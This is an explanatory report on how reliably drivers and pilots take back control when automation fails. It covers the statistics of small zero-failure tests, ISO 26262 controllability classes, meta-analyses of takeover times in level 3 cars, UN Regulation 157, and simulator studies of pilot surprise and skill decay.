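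Choosing participants is harder for car makers, because drivers get no training on a particular model. Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, considered whom to include in approval tests for driver assistance and automated driving. In principle, anyone with a licence qualifies. Older drivers may see and react less well but tend to anticipate more, while younger drivers have less practice at spotting hazards. Many owners learn about their car's automation only from the manual, and some have never used it.

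Westerhuis and colleagues note that a test with only the least skilled licensed drivers could give different results from one with average drivers, although it is difficult to define who the least skilled are. Who should take part depends on the claim being tested. A sample of weak drivers can show whether the design tolerates them, but estimating p for all owners requires a sample representative of all owners.

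### What an unbroken run of successes proves

Suppose a share s of all crews would respond correctly to a failure. If testers pick n crews at random, the chance that all of them succeed is sⁿ. When all n do succeed, testers by convention take the lowest plausible value of s to be the one that would give this result only a 5% chance. Setting sⁿ = 0.05 gives s = 0.05^(1/n), which is the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate.

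| Participants, all successful | Success rate is at least | p could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

Perfect performance by three crews therefore cannot rule out that most crews would fail. Nobody would expect most crews to fail with a competent design, and engineers may have good reasons for optimism, such as years of service with a similar display. But their confidence then comes from those reasons, and testing the three crews has added little to it.

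If one of 20 participants fails, the lower bound on the success rate drops from 86% to 78%. To show a 99% success rate with one participant failure allowed, testers need 473 participants instead of 299. Two pilots who work together count as one crew and give one result. If five crews each run ten scenarios, testers have five results for any one system failure, not 50, because only five crews have faced it.

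The formula also assumes a random sample of the eventual users, so if 299 test pilots all succeed, that is strong evidence only about test pilots. GAMA's method of choosing very experienced and very inexperienced pilots is sensible for exposing problems, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the bounds apply only loosely.

Testers can learn more from each participant by analysing response times rather than only passes and failures. If the times follow a bell curve, 20 drivers are enough to show that 99% would respond in time, provided that their average is about 3.3 standard deviations below the time limit. But takeover times seldom follow a bell curve. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, most drivers were quick but a few were very slow. The calculation depends most on the shape of the curve at the slow end, where a sample of 20 has almost no data.

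Westerhuis and colleagues calculated sample sizes for a different question, whether the average safety score of a system's users is above the lowest acceptable average. If the true average is a fifth of a standard deviation above that limit, the test needs 156 participants to have an 80% chance of approving the system, with a 5% risk of approving one that is only just unacceptable. For a 95% chance and a 1% risk, it needs 397. If the true average is only a tenth of a standard deviation above the limit, those numbers rise to 620 and 1,580. Even a test that large would assess only the average driver, but p depends on the drivers who do worst.

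### The car industry's 20-driver rule

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it rate each dangerous malfunction by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The third rating is called controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) explains that controllability classes are based on the probability that a driver, who is assumed to be attentive, avoids harm by reacting in time.

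| Class | Drivers who can avoid harm | Successes in a row needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No set percentage |
| C1 | 99% or more | 299 |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | 29 |
| C3 | Less than 90% | None |

The class affects how reliable the hardware must be. For a malfunction that could kill someone during everyday driving, C3 leads to the strictest integrity level, with a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. C2 leads to the next level down, with a target of 10⁻⁷. If engineers underestimate p in the formula U = λ × p and choose C2 instead of C3, they accept a λ ten times as high.

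The 2009 *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* from ACEA, the European car makers' association, offers three ways to establish the controllability of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). A company can convene a panel of experts from several fields, let the development team recommend approval itself, or test naive subjects, meaning ordinary drivers who don't know what will happen. The code came out of RESPONSE 3, a project with European Commission funding, and companies apply it voluntarily.

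Under the code, 20 valid results in a scenario, all successful, are sufficient evidence for C2 in the test with naive subjects. The resulting lower bound is 85% according to the code, close to the 86% in the table above. But C2 requires that at least 90% of drivers can control the malfunction, and showing that takes 29 successes without a failure. If only 88% of drivers could control it, the malfunction would be C3, but a test with 20 drivers would still have about an 8% chance of a perfect result.

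The rule is also hard to pass. A malfunction that 95% of drivers can control easily qualifies as C2, yet the chance that 20 drivers in a row will control it is only 36%. A company that fails may be tempted to repeat the test until all 20 drivers succeed. If it then reports only the last attempt, the 95% confidence no longer applies.

According to the code, proving C1 statistically takes too much effort, since it would require testing 299 drivers without a failure, and the company might have to start again after changing the system. Engineers therefore commonly use expert judgement to decide between C1 and C2. Using a computer model of the driver doesn't solve the problem, because checking the model's accuracy for the worst 1% of drivers takes just as many people.

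Car makers can recruit hundreds of people to try out automated vehicles. According to EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), more than 750 users tested 70 vehicles in seven countries during L3Pilot, a European research project on automated driving. Confronting hundreds of people with a dangerous failure that none of them expects is much harder.

The ISO classes assume an attentive driver, so 20 successes by alert drivers are also weak evidence about a level 3 car whose driver is reading when the takeover request comes. Supporting a claim about that situation requires testing at least 20 people who are reading when the request comes.

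Shinde and colleagues argue that a success rate alone is not statistically defensible. They propose new classes for driverless cars, based on how reliably the car can switch to a backup system and reach a safe state. Engineers would assign a class using the lower confidence bound and report the sample size, the operating conditions and the definition of failure. The same practice would improve tests of people. For example, a company would report "at least 86%, from 20 attentive drivers on a dry road" instead of "100%".

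### Finding faults and estimating rates

A manufacturer can reply that small tests are meant to find design faults, not to measure a success rate. This is close to GAMA's description of the objective, which is to observe how a varied group of users interacts with the flight deck, sometimes in unexpected ways. If a confusing display causes a problem for a share q of crews, the chance that at least one of n crews will have the problem is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

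| Crews affected by the fault | Chance that 3 crews reveal it | Chance that 5 crews reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 97% |
| 1 in 5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 5% |

A small test can therefore find faults that affect a large share of users, particularly if the engineers fix what they find and test again with new crews. If half of all pilots misread a warning, testing five crews is a cheap and effective way to discover it. But such a small test can't support a safety assessment's claim that crews will almost always respond correctly, even if it finds no problems. Five crews would probably not reveal a fault that defeats one crew in 20, and that failure rate is far too high if the crew's response is all that prevents a crash.

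Small tests are better at disproving a high success rate than at confirming one. Suppose assessors assume that only one crew in 1,000 will fail. If they were right, the chance of any failure among five crews would be 0.5%, so a single failure is strong evidence that the assumption is wrong.

How testers treat a crew that fails therefore matters. They may suspect poor training or an unusual pilot, sometimes correctly. Cardosi and colleagues report that the FAA division has relied on undocumented expert judgement to decide when a crew may try again and when to discount a pilot as an outlier. They recommend formal rules. Testers should set those rules before the first crew flies, because excluding one failed crew out of three can remove a serious warning and leave a perfect score.

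Records from normal operations can supply the large samples that tests lack. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, used data from 30 million flights over five years to measure how pilots perform in events such as stalls and aircraft coming too close together. With that much data, analysts can study events too rare to appear in any simulator test. But the records cover only aircraft and equipment already in service, and a regulator has to decide about a new system before any airline has flown it.

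## How quickly and how well do drivers take back control?

In a level 3 car, p depends largely on what drivers do in the seconds after a takeover request. Researchers have measured this in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators. Many had only about 20 participants, but reviewers have pooled the results to find out what makes takeovers faster or slower.

### The steps of a takeover

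Suppose a driver is reading a magazine when the car requests a takeover. The driver has to notice the signal, look up, put the magazine down, and get both hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals. The driver must also work out what is happening on the road, decide what to do, and brake or steer. After that, the driver has to bring the car back to a steady course. Some steps overlap, since people can look at the road while they reach for the wheel.

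Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, distinguish three kinds of change a driver makes when taking back control: sensory (where they look and listen), motor (posture and free hands) and cognitive (switching tasks). Different activities delay different changes. In a Wizard of Oz test on real roads, drivers who were feeling for an object in a bag on the back seat when the request came took 5.1 seconds on average to take over, while drivers who had not turned round took 3 to 3.6 seconds.

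The time at which drivers first touch the wheel is easy to record, but it poorly predicts the later steps of taking back control. Drivers playing Tetris on a mounted tablet looked up about two seconds later than drivers listening to an audiobook, but they did not touch the wheel or switch off the automation significantly later. In another experiment that Jarosch and colleagues describe, drivers who had been watching a video or reading the news put their hands on the wheel about as quickly as drivers with nothing to do, but then steered worse.

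*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, suggests that getting into position is largely a reflex. Two research teams found that it took about the same time in different takeover situations. The review therefore counts takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This is a better endpoint than the first touch of the controls, although a startled driver can pass either threshold before understanding the scene.

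### What the largest review found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation among these averages, not among individual drivers.

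The researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to isolate a cause. They also looked for correlations across all the studies and fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of information. The table gives the main results from the paired comparisons.

| Change in the test | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
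| Task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s |

The last row is based on five or fewer studies for each type of warning, but the combined model also linked sound and vibration to faster takeovers. In that model, a driver who is doing a visual task and hears a takeover request less than about eight seconds before a potential collision takes over in 2.15 seconds on average. A handheld device raises this to 2.71 seconds. If no collision is expected within 15 seconds, the average is 3.43 seconds.

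Handheld devices probably slow drivers down because moving the arms takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers reading on a handheld tablet needed 2.8 seconds when they had to steer, compared with 2.25 seconds for drivers whose tablet was mounted in the car. When they had to brake, which doesn't require free hands, the gap was only 0.2 seconds.

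The overall mean of 2.72 seconds is probably too short for an owner's first takeover. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, so many of the times come from people who had already practised. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. However, drivers may respond faster on a real road than in a simulator, as Eriksson and colleagues found.

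Liang and colleagues calculate that 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers took an average of only 1.14 seconds, shorter than in the simulator results. These takeovers come from road tests in California, where trained safety drivers were waiting to intervene, so they are poor evidence about ordinary owners. Liang and colleagues nevertheless treat the gap as a difference between real cars and simulators.

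### Where a later review disagrees

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis of the National Technical University of Athens later analysed 51 studies of takeovers at levels 2 and 3, in work summarised by NRSO, the university's road safety observatory. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that takeover requests shorten takeover times and longer time budgets lengthen them, but the sizes of the effects differ. They associate a request with a 65% shorter takeover time, a much larger effect than Zhang's 0.58 seconds. They associate each extra second of time budget with a 1.8% longer takeover time, so ten more seconds would add only about a fifth.

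The two reviews reach opposite results on urgency and traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis associate urgent requests with takeover times 37% longer, while Zhang and colleagues found shorter times in all three of their analyses. This may be because Sekadakis and Yannis's model already accounts for the time budget, so its estimate for urgency may reflect other features of the scene, such as how hard it is to understand.

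The Athens review also links each step up in traffic volume to an 11% shorter takeover time, perhaps because drivers pay more attention in busy traffic. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that traffic added about half a second. In a controlled simulator experiment, Körber and colleagues (2016) varied the number of surrounding cars, and young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Zhang's result is more credible because this experiment also found slower takeovers in heavier traffic, and comparisons across studies can't separate the effect of traffic from everything else that differed between them.

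### Why averages mislead

Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, whom an average can hide. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of take-over times rises with the mean (r = 0.82). A condition that slows the average driver therefore tends to make times more varied and to delay the slowest drivers even more.

The slowest takeover times can also grow for reasons that have little to do with a typical driver. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which some distracted drivers were late to notice a visual-only request. The time within which 95% of drivers took over went from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds.

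### Worked example: a seven-second time budget

If a car requests a takeover seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle, and the driver needs the last two seconds to swerve, the driver must start to act within five seconds. Liang and colleagues list the means and standard deviations below for Körber's young drivers with no other task. The other columns assume that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed distribution in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve.

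If takeover times in seconds follow a lognormal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, their logarithm has variance σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and mean μ = ln m − σ²/2. In light traffic, σ is 0.36 and μ is 0.88. The logarithm of five seconds is 1.61, about two standard deviations above μ, so about 2% of drivers would miss a five-second limit.

| Traffic | Mean (standard deviation) | 95th percentile | Drivers who act too late |
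|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 s (0.97 s) | 4.4 s | 2.3% |
| Medium | 3.32 s (1.44 s) | 6.0 s | 12% |
| Heavy | 3.52 s (1.17 s) | 5.7 s | 11% |

The average driver takes back control less than a second later in heavy traffic than in light traffic and still has about 1.5 seconds to spare, but the share who act too late is nearly five times as high. Drivers in medium traffic are faster on average than those in heavy traffic, but slightly more of them act too late because their takeover times vary more.

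If drivers' response times followed the same distributions, limiting late responses to 1% would require a time budget of 7.6 seconds in light traffic, 10.0 seconds in medium traffic and 9.1 seconds in heavy traffic. Even then, p would be higher than 1%, because some drivers act in time but do the wrong thing.

The curve also describes only awake volunteers in a laboratory, so it cannot show how often car owners fall asleep at the wheel. Zhang and colleagues point out that real accidents may involve extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that their data are unsuitable for estimating crash risk or setting a safe time budget.

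### Why drivers with more time are slower but often safer

Drivers take longer to take back control when they have a longer time budget. An experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), listed in the review by Liang and colleagues, shows why this usually isn't a reason to avoid generous budgets.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
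| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

When the time budget rose from 3 to 7 seconds, drivers took less than a second longer to act, which left them more than three extra seconds to brake, steer and correct mistakes. Wu and colleagues recommended the 15-second budget, although drivers were a second slower with it than with the shortest one.

Zhang and colleagues explain the slower responses using earlier research on braking, which distinguished a driver's ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers who can see that nothing is about to happen may check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so their times show how fast they chose to respond rather than how fast they could. This may also be why Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people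 have slower reactions, but they may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

A test has to match the urgency of the situation it is meant to represent. Some drivers with plenty of time may want to finish a message before taking back control, so an average of five seconds on a quiet motorway does not prove that drivers would need five seconds in an emergency. For the same reason, an average of two seconds in an emergency does not show that drivers would respond that quickly when they have more time.

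Evidence that longer time budgets also improve takeover quality comes from individual experiments. Liang and colleagues credit Zhang's review with this finding, but that review covered only takeover time. Several teams found that drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered violently. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds with drivers who were reading, typing or napping. The probability of a crash levelled off near zero once the budget exceeded 10 seconds.

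The difference between ability and motivation also helps explain a correlation in the Athens review, where shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, less stable lane keeping and somewhat more crashes. Emergencies make drivers respond quickly and also make crashes more likely, so the correlation doesn't show that responding quickly causes crashes. Among drivers who face the same emergency, the slower ones tend to do worse. In three experiments, drivers with more demanding tasks took longer to take over and collided more often.

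### Why simple experiments give better results

*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 papers containing 150 average takeover times. It used a clustering algorithm to sort these into four groups with similar simulators, tasks, warnings, time budgets, participants and journals, then compared the results.

| Most common features of the group | Mean takeover time | Mean crash rate |
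|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity simulator, compulsory task | 2.54 s | 15.4% |
| High-fidelity simulator, compulsory task less common | 2.64 s | 1.7% |
| Low-fidelity simulator, no task, no takeover request | 1.55 s | 0% |
| Medium-fidelity simulator, longest time budgets | 3.18 s | Not reported |

The simple experiments in low-fidelity simulators had the shortest times and no crashes, but this group includes only 15 average times and four crash rates. Its drivers were also undistracted, so either the simulators or the lack of distraction could explain the results. Lack of distraction is the more likely cause, because a driver with nothing else to do is probably watching the road already, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator fidelity after accounting for other features of the experiments. Soares and colleagues recommend using such experiments as a baseline, since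 they don't represent the range of situations on real roads.

Average takeover times in the two groups with high-fidelity simulators differ by only a tenth of a second, but the crash rate in one is about nine times that in the other. In a safety case based on takeover time alone, the two groups would appear equally safe.

Most of the literature measures how soon drivers act rather than how often they crash. Only eight of the 36 papers reported whether drivers crashed, and in four of those none did. In the other four, crash rates ranged from 0 to 60%, depending on the time budget, the task and where drivers were looking. One team classified drivers by how much they watched the road during automated driving. Those who watched it least crashed in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for those who watched it most.

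### How much time is enough?

The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for taking back control. The recommendations differ partly because the studies differ in traffic, drivers' tasks and researchers' aims. Wan and Wu wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, and considered 10 seconds acceptable. In another study, older people said they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

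Liang and colleagues propose that the car adapt the time budget to the situation by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. The prediction could use, for example, a camera that detects whether the driver is holding something. In the studies they compare, the average takeover time is 2.65 seconds and the average buffer is 6 seconds. These figures come mostly from mean times, so they describe a comfortable margin for a typical driver. Slower takeovers and errors in the car's prediction would reduce that margin.

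They also expect too much time to make takeovers worse, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm or find the wait annoying. They draw the relationship between time budget and takeover outcomes as an inverted U, with the best outcomes at a moderate budget. The shape is a hypothesis, and they propose experiments to measure it. Existing evidence that too little time is dangerous is much stronger than evidence that too much time makes takeovers worse.

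A car can give only as much notice as its sensors allow. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in ten seconds. It can warn the driver far in advance that a motorway is ending, but it may not detect cargo that has fallen onto the road until it is much closer. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors, or cars that warn each other, over new kinds of alarm that might save a fraction of a second.

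UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping systems, deals with this problem by requiring the car to keep driving after it requests a takeover. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It must make the warning more insistent after four seconds at the latest. A severe fault is an exception, and the car may then start to stop at once. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. (The regulation also uses a model of a careful driver to decide which collisions the car must be able to avoid.)

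Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in Zhang's review, and most of the drivers in these experiments would meet it easily, but some would not. The slowest driver in Eriksson's simulator took almost 26 seconds. Under the regulation, the car would already have been braking or stationary by then, which is far better than hitting an obstacle but can still be dangerous on a fast road.

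Because the car can stop itself, a response after the ten seconds need not cause harm, whereas in most simulator experiments a driver who does nothing within the time budget crashes. For these cars, p should therefore include only late responses that the automatic stop doesn't make safe. The regulation's waiting period does little to prevent a different failure, in which the driver responds within three seconds, switches off a system that was handling the situation, and then steers badly. To measure that risk, testers have to keep tracking the car after the takeover.

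### What became of level 3 cars

Few drivers in Europe and the United States ever had the chance to use conditional automation. Mercedes-Benz received German approval for its Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021 and brought it to the United States in late 2023. According to InsideEVs, it was the only certified level 3 system there. EVMagz reports that American drivers had ten seconds to take back control after a request and could use the system only on selected highways in California and Nevada, in good weather and behind another vehicle.

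BMW followed in Germany in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series. The system worked at up to 60 km/h, as BMW Group had announced in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023), and cost 6,000 euros extra, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes later raised the speed limit of its own system in Germany to 95 km/h.

Both companies dropped these systems from the revised versions of their flagship cars in 2026. BMWBLOG reports that BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said demand was too low to make the system profitable. S&P Global (2026) adds that the systems were of limited use and switched off regularly, which disappointed customers. Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot and Fiat, had already shelved its level 3 programme in 2025.

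The manufacturers attribute the withdrawal to cost and demand, so it is not evidence that drivers failed to take over safely. But it means there is very little experience from ordinary owners to check the simulator results against. The cars sold to customers also drove themselves mainly in slow traffic or under other tight restrictions, while many experiments simulate takeovers at 100 km/h or more.

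Level 3 may return. In late November, Padeanu (2026) reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW is still developing it. Reports about Mercedes's plans conflict. WardsAuto wrote that the company was working on a level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). But a Chinese news report from November, 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), quotes Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, as planning to skip level 3 and go to level 4, with mass production after 2030.

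For now, Mercedes and BMW are concentrating on more capable level 2 systems. Mercedes's replacement for Drive Pilot can change lanes, make turns and respond to traffic lights in cities and on motorways. However, the driver has to notice problems without a warning, and some drivers fail to act even when they are watching the road.

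## How do pilots respond when automation fails or surprises them?

Airline pilots ought to be better fallback operators than car owners because they practise failures in simulators, normally work in pairs, and often have minutes to deal with a problem at cruising altitude. Designers and regulators still have to assume how long a crew will take to respond, with little published evidence to guide them. Cardosi and colleagues, who searched for such data at the Volpe Center, note that manufacturers rarely publish the response times and error rates they measure.

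Some of the oldest figures come from simulator studies of one aircraft in the early 1980s. When an alert called for immediate action, pilots needed 2 to 3 seconds to detect it, 5 to 6 to decide what to do and 1 to 2 to start acting. The researchers concluded that a pilot should have 8 to 11 seconds to respond. Deciding takes more than half of that time, so a more noticeable alarm could save only a second or two.

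Other allowances rest on judgement. In January 2009, birds knocked out both engines of a US Airways A320, and the crew ditched in the Hudson River. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board later ran simulations to test whether the aircraft could have glided to an airport. They allowed 35 seconds for the crew to recognise the bird strike, work out how much thrust they had lost and decide what to do. Cardosi and colleagues note that the investigators cited no data for this figure. The delay matters a great deal because a simulated pilot who turns back at once keeps height that a real crew would lose while working out what had happened.

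*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) quotes much shorter times from the FAA's flight-test guidance. The FAA accepts a three-second delay before a pilot corrects for an autopilot malfunction in climb, cruise or descent, and a one-second delay on approach, when the crew should be watching closely. Both delays start when the pilot recognises the malfunction.

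Cardosi and colleagues advise readers to treat performance in a simulator as the best case, because fatigue, workload, training and airline culture affect pilots in service. By contrast, drivers in Eriksson's study took back control faster on the motorway than in the simulator, but unlike a pilot halfway through a night flight, they were expecting a request every 30 to 45 seconds.

### The first action and the right action

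Chandra and colleagues describe an experiment by Beringer and Harris (1997) on autopilot failures in a simulated Piper Malibu, a light aircraft. General aviation pilots with at least 300 flight hours faced four kinds of failure, and the experiment timed recognition and response together. Pilots noticed a fast roll most easily and had the most trouble diagnosing a slow change of pitch, at 0.2 degrees per second.

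In another of the four failures, the electric trim ran away and pushed the nose up. The only fix was to pull a circuit breaker. The 25 pilots took 10.46 seconds on average to react, and all but one took more than three seconds. They then took another 35.4 seconds on average to pull the breaker, and the slowest took almost 110. Only three pilots chose the best response, which was to hold down the autopilot disconnect switch and then pull the breaker.

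The fault therefore lasted about 46 seconds on average, and an engineer who timed only the first action would have missed three-quarters of it. Airline pilots might well have done better, but the same gap between acting and acting correctly appears in their responses to ground-proximity warnings, which tell a crew to pull up before they hit terrain. Data reported by the Flight Safety Foundation show that pilots most often respond within about two seconds, whatever the type of alert. In an earlier foundation study, from 1986, pilots responded within about five seconds, but many raised the nose too slowly and too little to have survived.

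A slower response can be better. Chandra and colleagues describe a 1997 comparison of crews who worked through emergencies from memory with crews who used a short printed checklist. The checklist crews took longer, but they left out fewer steps, made fewer mistakes and got higher marks from their instructors.

### What happens when pilots don't expect the failure

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised the results in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the emergencies matched the ones in training, all 18 pilots responded correctly to every one. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in forms that training does not normally use, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

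A manufacturer that had run only the first half of this experiment would have seen a perfect score from all 18 pilots, which would put p at no more than 15% with 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to emergencies that look as they do in training. Geven's explanation is that standard drills skip recognising the problem, because pilots know what is coming and when. Pilots mostly practise responding to a known emergency, which is a separate skill from working out which emergency it is.

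The experiment changed both the form of the emergency and whether pilots expected it, so it can't isolate the effect of surprise. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman and colleagues tried to isolate it by giving 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flight hours, exactly the same stall twice in a moving simulator. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to push the nose down before doing much else.

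The researchers told the pilots that one of the stalls would happen as they crossed a landmark. Before the other, the surprise stall, they said that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of motion, was starting. Just as that stall began, they asked the pilot to read a sickness scale placed low down by the throttles. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first and half second.

The researchers checked four parts of the recovery: whether the pilot disconnected the automatic throttle early, pushed the nose down first, avoided pulling up again too soon, and used the pitch trim. The share of pilots who did each one correctly was 25 to 50 percent lower in the surprise stall. Six pilots did equally well both times, 14 did worse when surprised, and none did better. If surprise made no difference, the chance of all 14 changes going in the same direction would be about 1 in 8,000.

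All 20 pilots nevertheless recovered without a dramatic loss of height, so the experiment shows that surprise made them less accurate but does not estimate how often it causes a crash. The effect could be larger in service, because these pilots, unlike those on an ordinary flight, had practised stall recovery minutes earlier, and they reported no more anxiety in the surprise stall than in the expected one. It could also be smaller, because the practice was short and several pilots missed steps even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues accept that fully trained pilots might resist surprise better.

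Automation can also surprise pilots when nothing has broken. In an experiment that Cardosi and colleagues describe, Dehais and colleagues (2015) asked pilots from a French aerospace engineering school to speed up and descend 5,000 feet at a rate of at least 1,000 feet per minute. The two instructions conflicted because doing both would have made the aircraft go too fast, so the automation levelled it off, as designed.

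Of the 16 pilots, only seven worked out what had happened and reduced speed, taking 18 seconds on average. The other nine did not understand why the aircraft had stopped descending. When the researchers added a cue showing the conflict between the pilot's settings and the autopilot's behaviour, all the pilots responded correctly and sooner.

The failure rate of nine in 16 can't be reliably applied to other pilots, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 80% and these pilots had between 15 and 700 hours of experience with automated functions, far less than most airline captains. The effect of the cue is more useful, because it shows that the pilots had no trouble reducing speed once they knew they had to. They lacked information, which a designer can supply more cheaply than an airline can supply training.

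These experiments fit a distinction between three kinds of emergency that Hopf-Weichel and colleagues drew in 1979 from work with military pilots. A single malfunction with clear signs needs little thought, because the pilot recognises it and carries out a rehearsed response. If the signs are ambiguous, or several things fail in sequence, the pilot has to judge which procedures apply. If nobody foresaw the malfunction, there is no procedure, and the signs may be misleading. The 8 to 11 seconds from the 1980s apply to the first kind of emergency, but accidents often involve the other two. Mumaw, in *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, reviewed 46 accidents between 1998 and 2014. In the vast majority, either no alert warned the crew of the hazard or the alert did not help them enough.

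### Do pilots lose the skills they need?

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they rarely use. Airline pilots, for example, must memorise the opening steps of some emergency checklists but seldom need them. Au (2005), as summarised by Chandra and colleagues, sat 16 Boeing 737 pilots in front of a poster of their flight deck and described the signs of five failures. He had said he was designing a new alerting system, so they had no reason to revise. The pilots had trouble identifying the failures and choosing the right procedures. They also added, omitted or reordered steps, even though nothing was at stake and they could consult the handbook.

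Au reports that airline pilots study these steps only before a proficiency check, every 6 or 12 months. The US military pilots in the 1979 study reviewed theirs at least three times a month. Airline pilots tested in a simulator soon after a check will therefore be near their best. The number of steps pilots must remember also varies by airline, from 1 to 87 across 11 operators.

In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) studied what pilots forget after time away from flying. They compared eight current pilots with eight who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Each pilot flew seven scenarios, most of them parts of a flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, in an A320 or 737 simulator. Knowledge of how the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer work together seemed to fade more than other knowledge.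 Pilots' ability to gather and combine information and make estimates declined more than their ability to plan or communicate.

The pattern is worrying because pilots need that knowledge to understand an automation surprise. But time away from flying is different from flying with the autopilot on, and Lubold and colleagues found that time away did not fully explain the decline. With eight pilots in each group, differences between individual pilots could also explain some of it.

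Chandra and colleagues cite a 1998 study by aircraft makers' associations, which found that engines had become much more reliable over about 20 years. Yet the rate of accidents in which an engine malfunctioned and the crew responded inappropriately had stayed about the same per departure. In the formula U = λ × p, the failure rate λ had fallen and the accident rate U had not, so p, the share of failures that crews mishandle, must have risen. For example, if engines fail a fifth as often and the accident rate doesn't change, crews must be mishandling five times the share of failures.

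This is about as close as aviation data come to Bainbridge's prediction, but it has other explanations. The associations pointed out that earlier pilots had often started as flight engineers, who became experts on engines. Better engineering may also have removed the easy failures first, which would leave crews with a harder mix of failures.

In a review of 476 accidents from 1990 to 2000, Roelen and Wever (2005) judged the crew's response to a system failure inappropriate in 25% of cases with older aircraft and only 4% with the latest ones. Newer flight decks may well help crews respond appropriately. However, the review included only accidents, so it can't show how often crews respond correctly and avoid one. They also counted a response as inappropriate if it departed from the manufacturer's manual, even when the crew was following its airline's instructions.

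### Measuring what pilots do on ordinary flights

Both problems come from starting with accidents. McCollum explains in *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* that MITRE's analysts started with ordinary airline flights instead. They searched 30 million flights for stalls and close encounters, which left 16,000 flight records. Because airliners record alerts, button presses and control movements, the analysts could time the whole recovery and each step, and see whether the crew performed the steps in the right order.

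They then compared the time the crew took with the time available, and from this estimated p, the probability that a crew would fail by running out of time, making a mistake or both. This estimate is for real crews who did not know that anyone was testing them, so it combines realism and numbers in a way that no simulator study can.

Recorders, however, show when a pilot pushed the nose down but not when the pilot noticed the problem or what the pilot believed was wrong. If a failure triggers no alert, there may be no clear point from which to time the response. The selection also leaves out every crew that saw a stall coming and prevented it, so the results describe only how crews recover once a stall develops.

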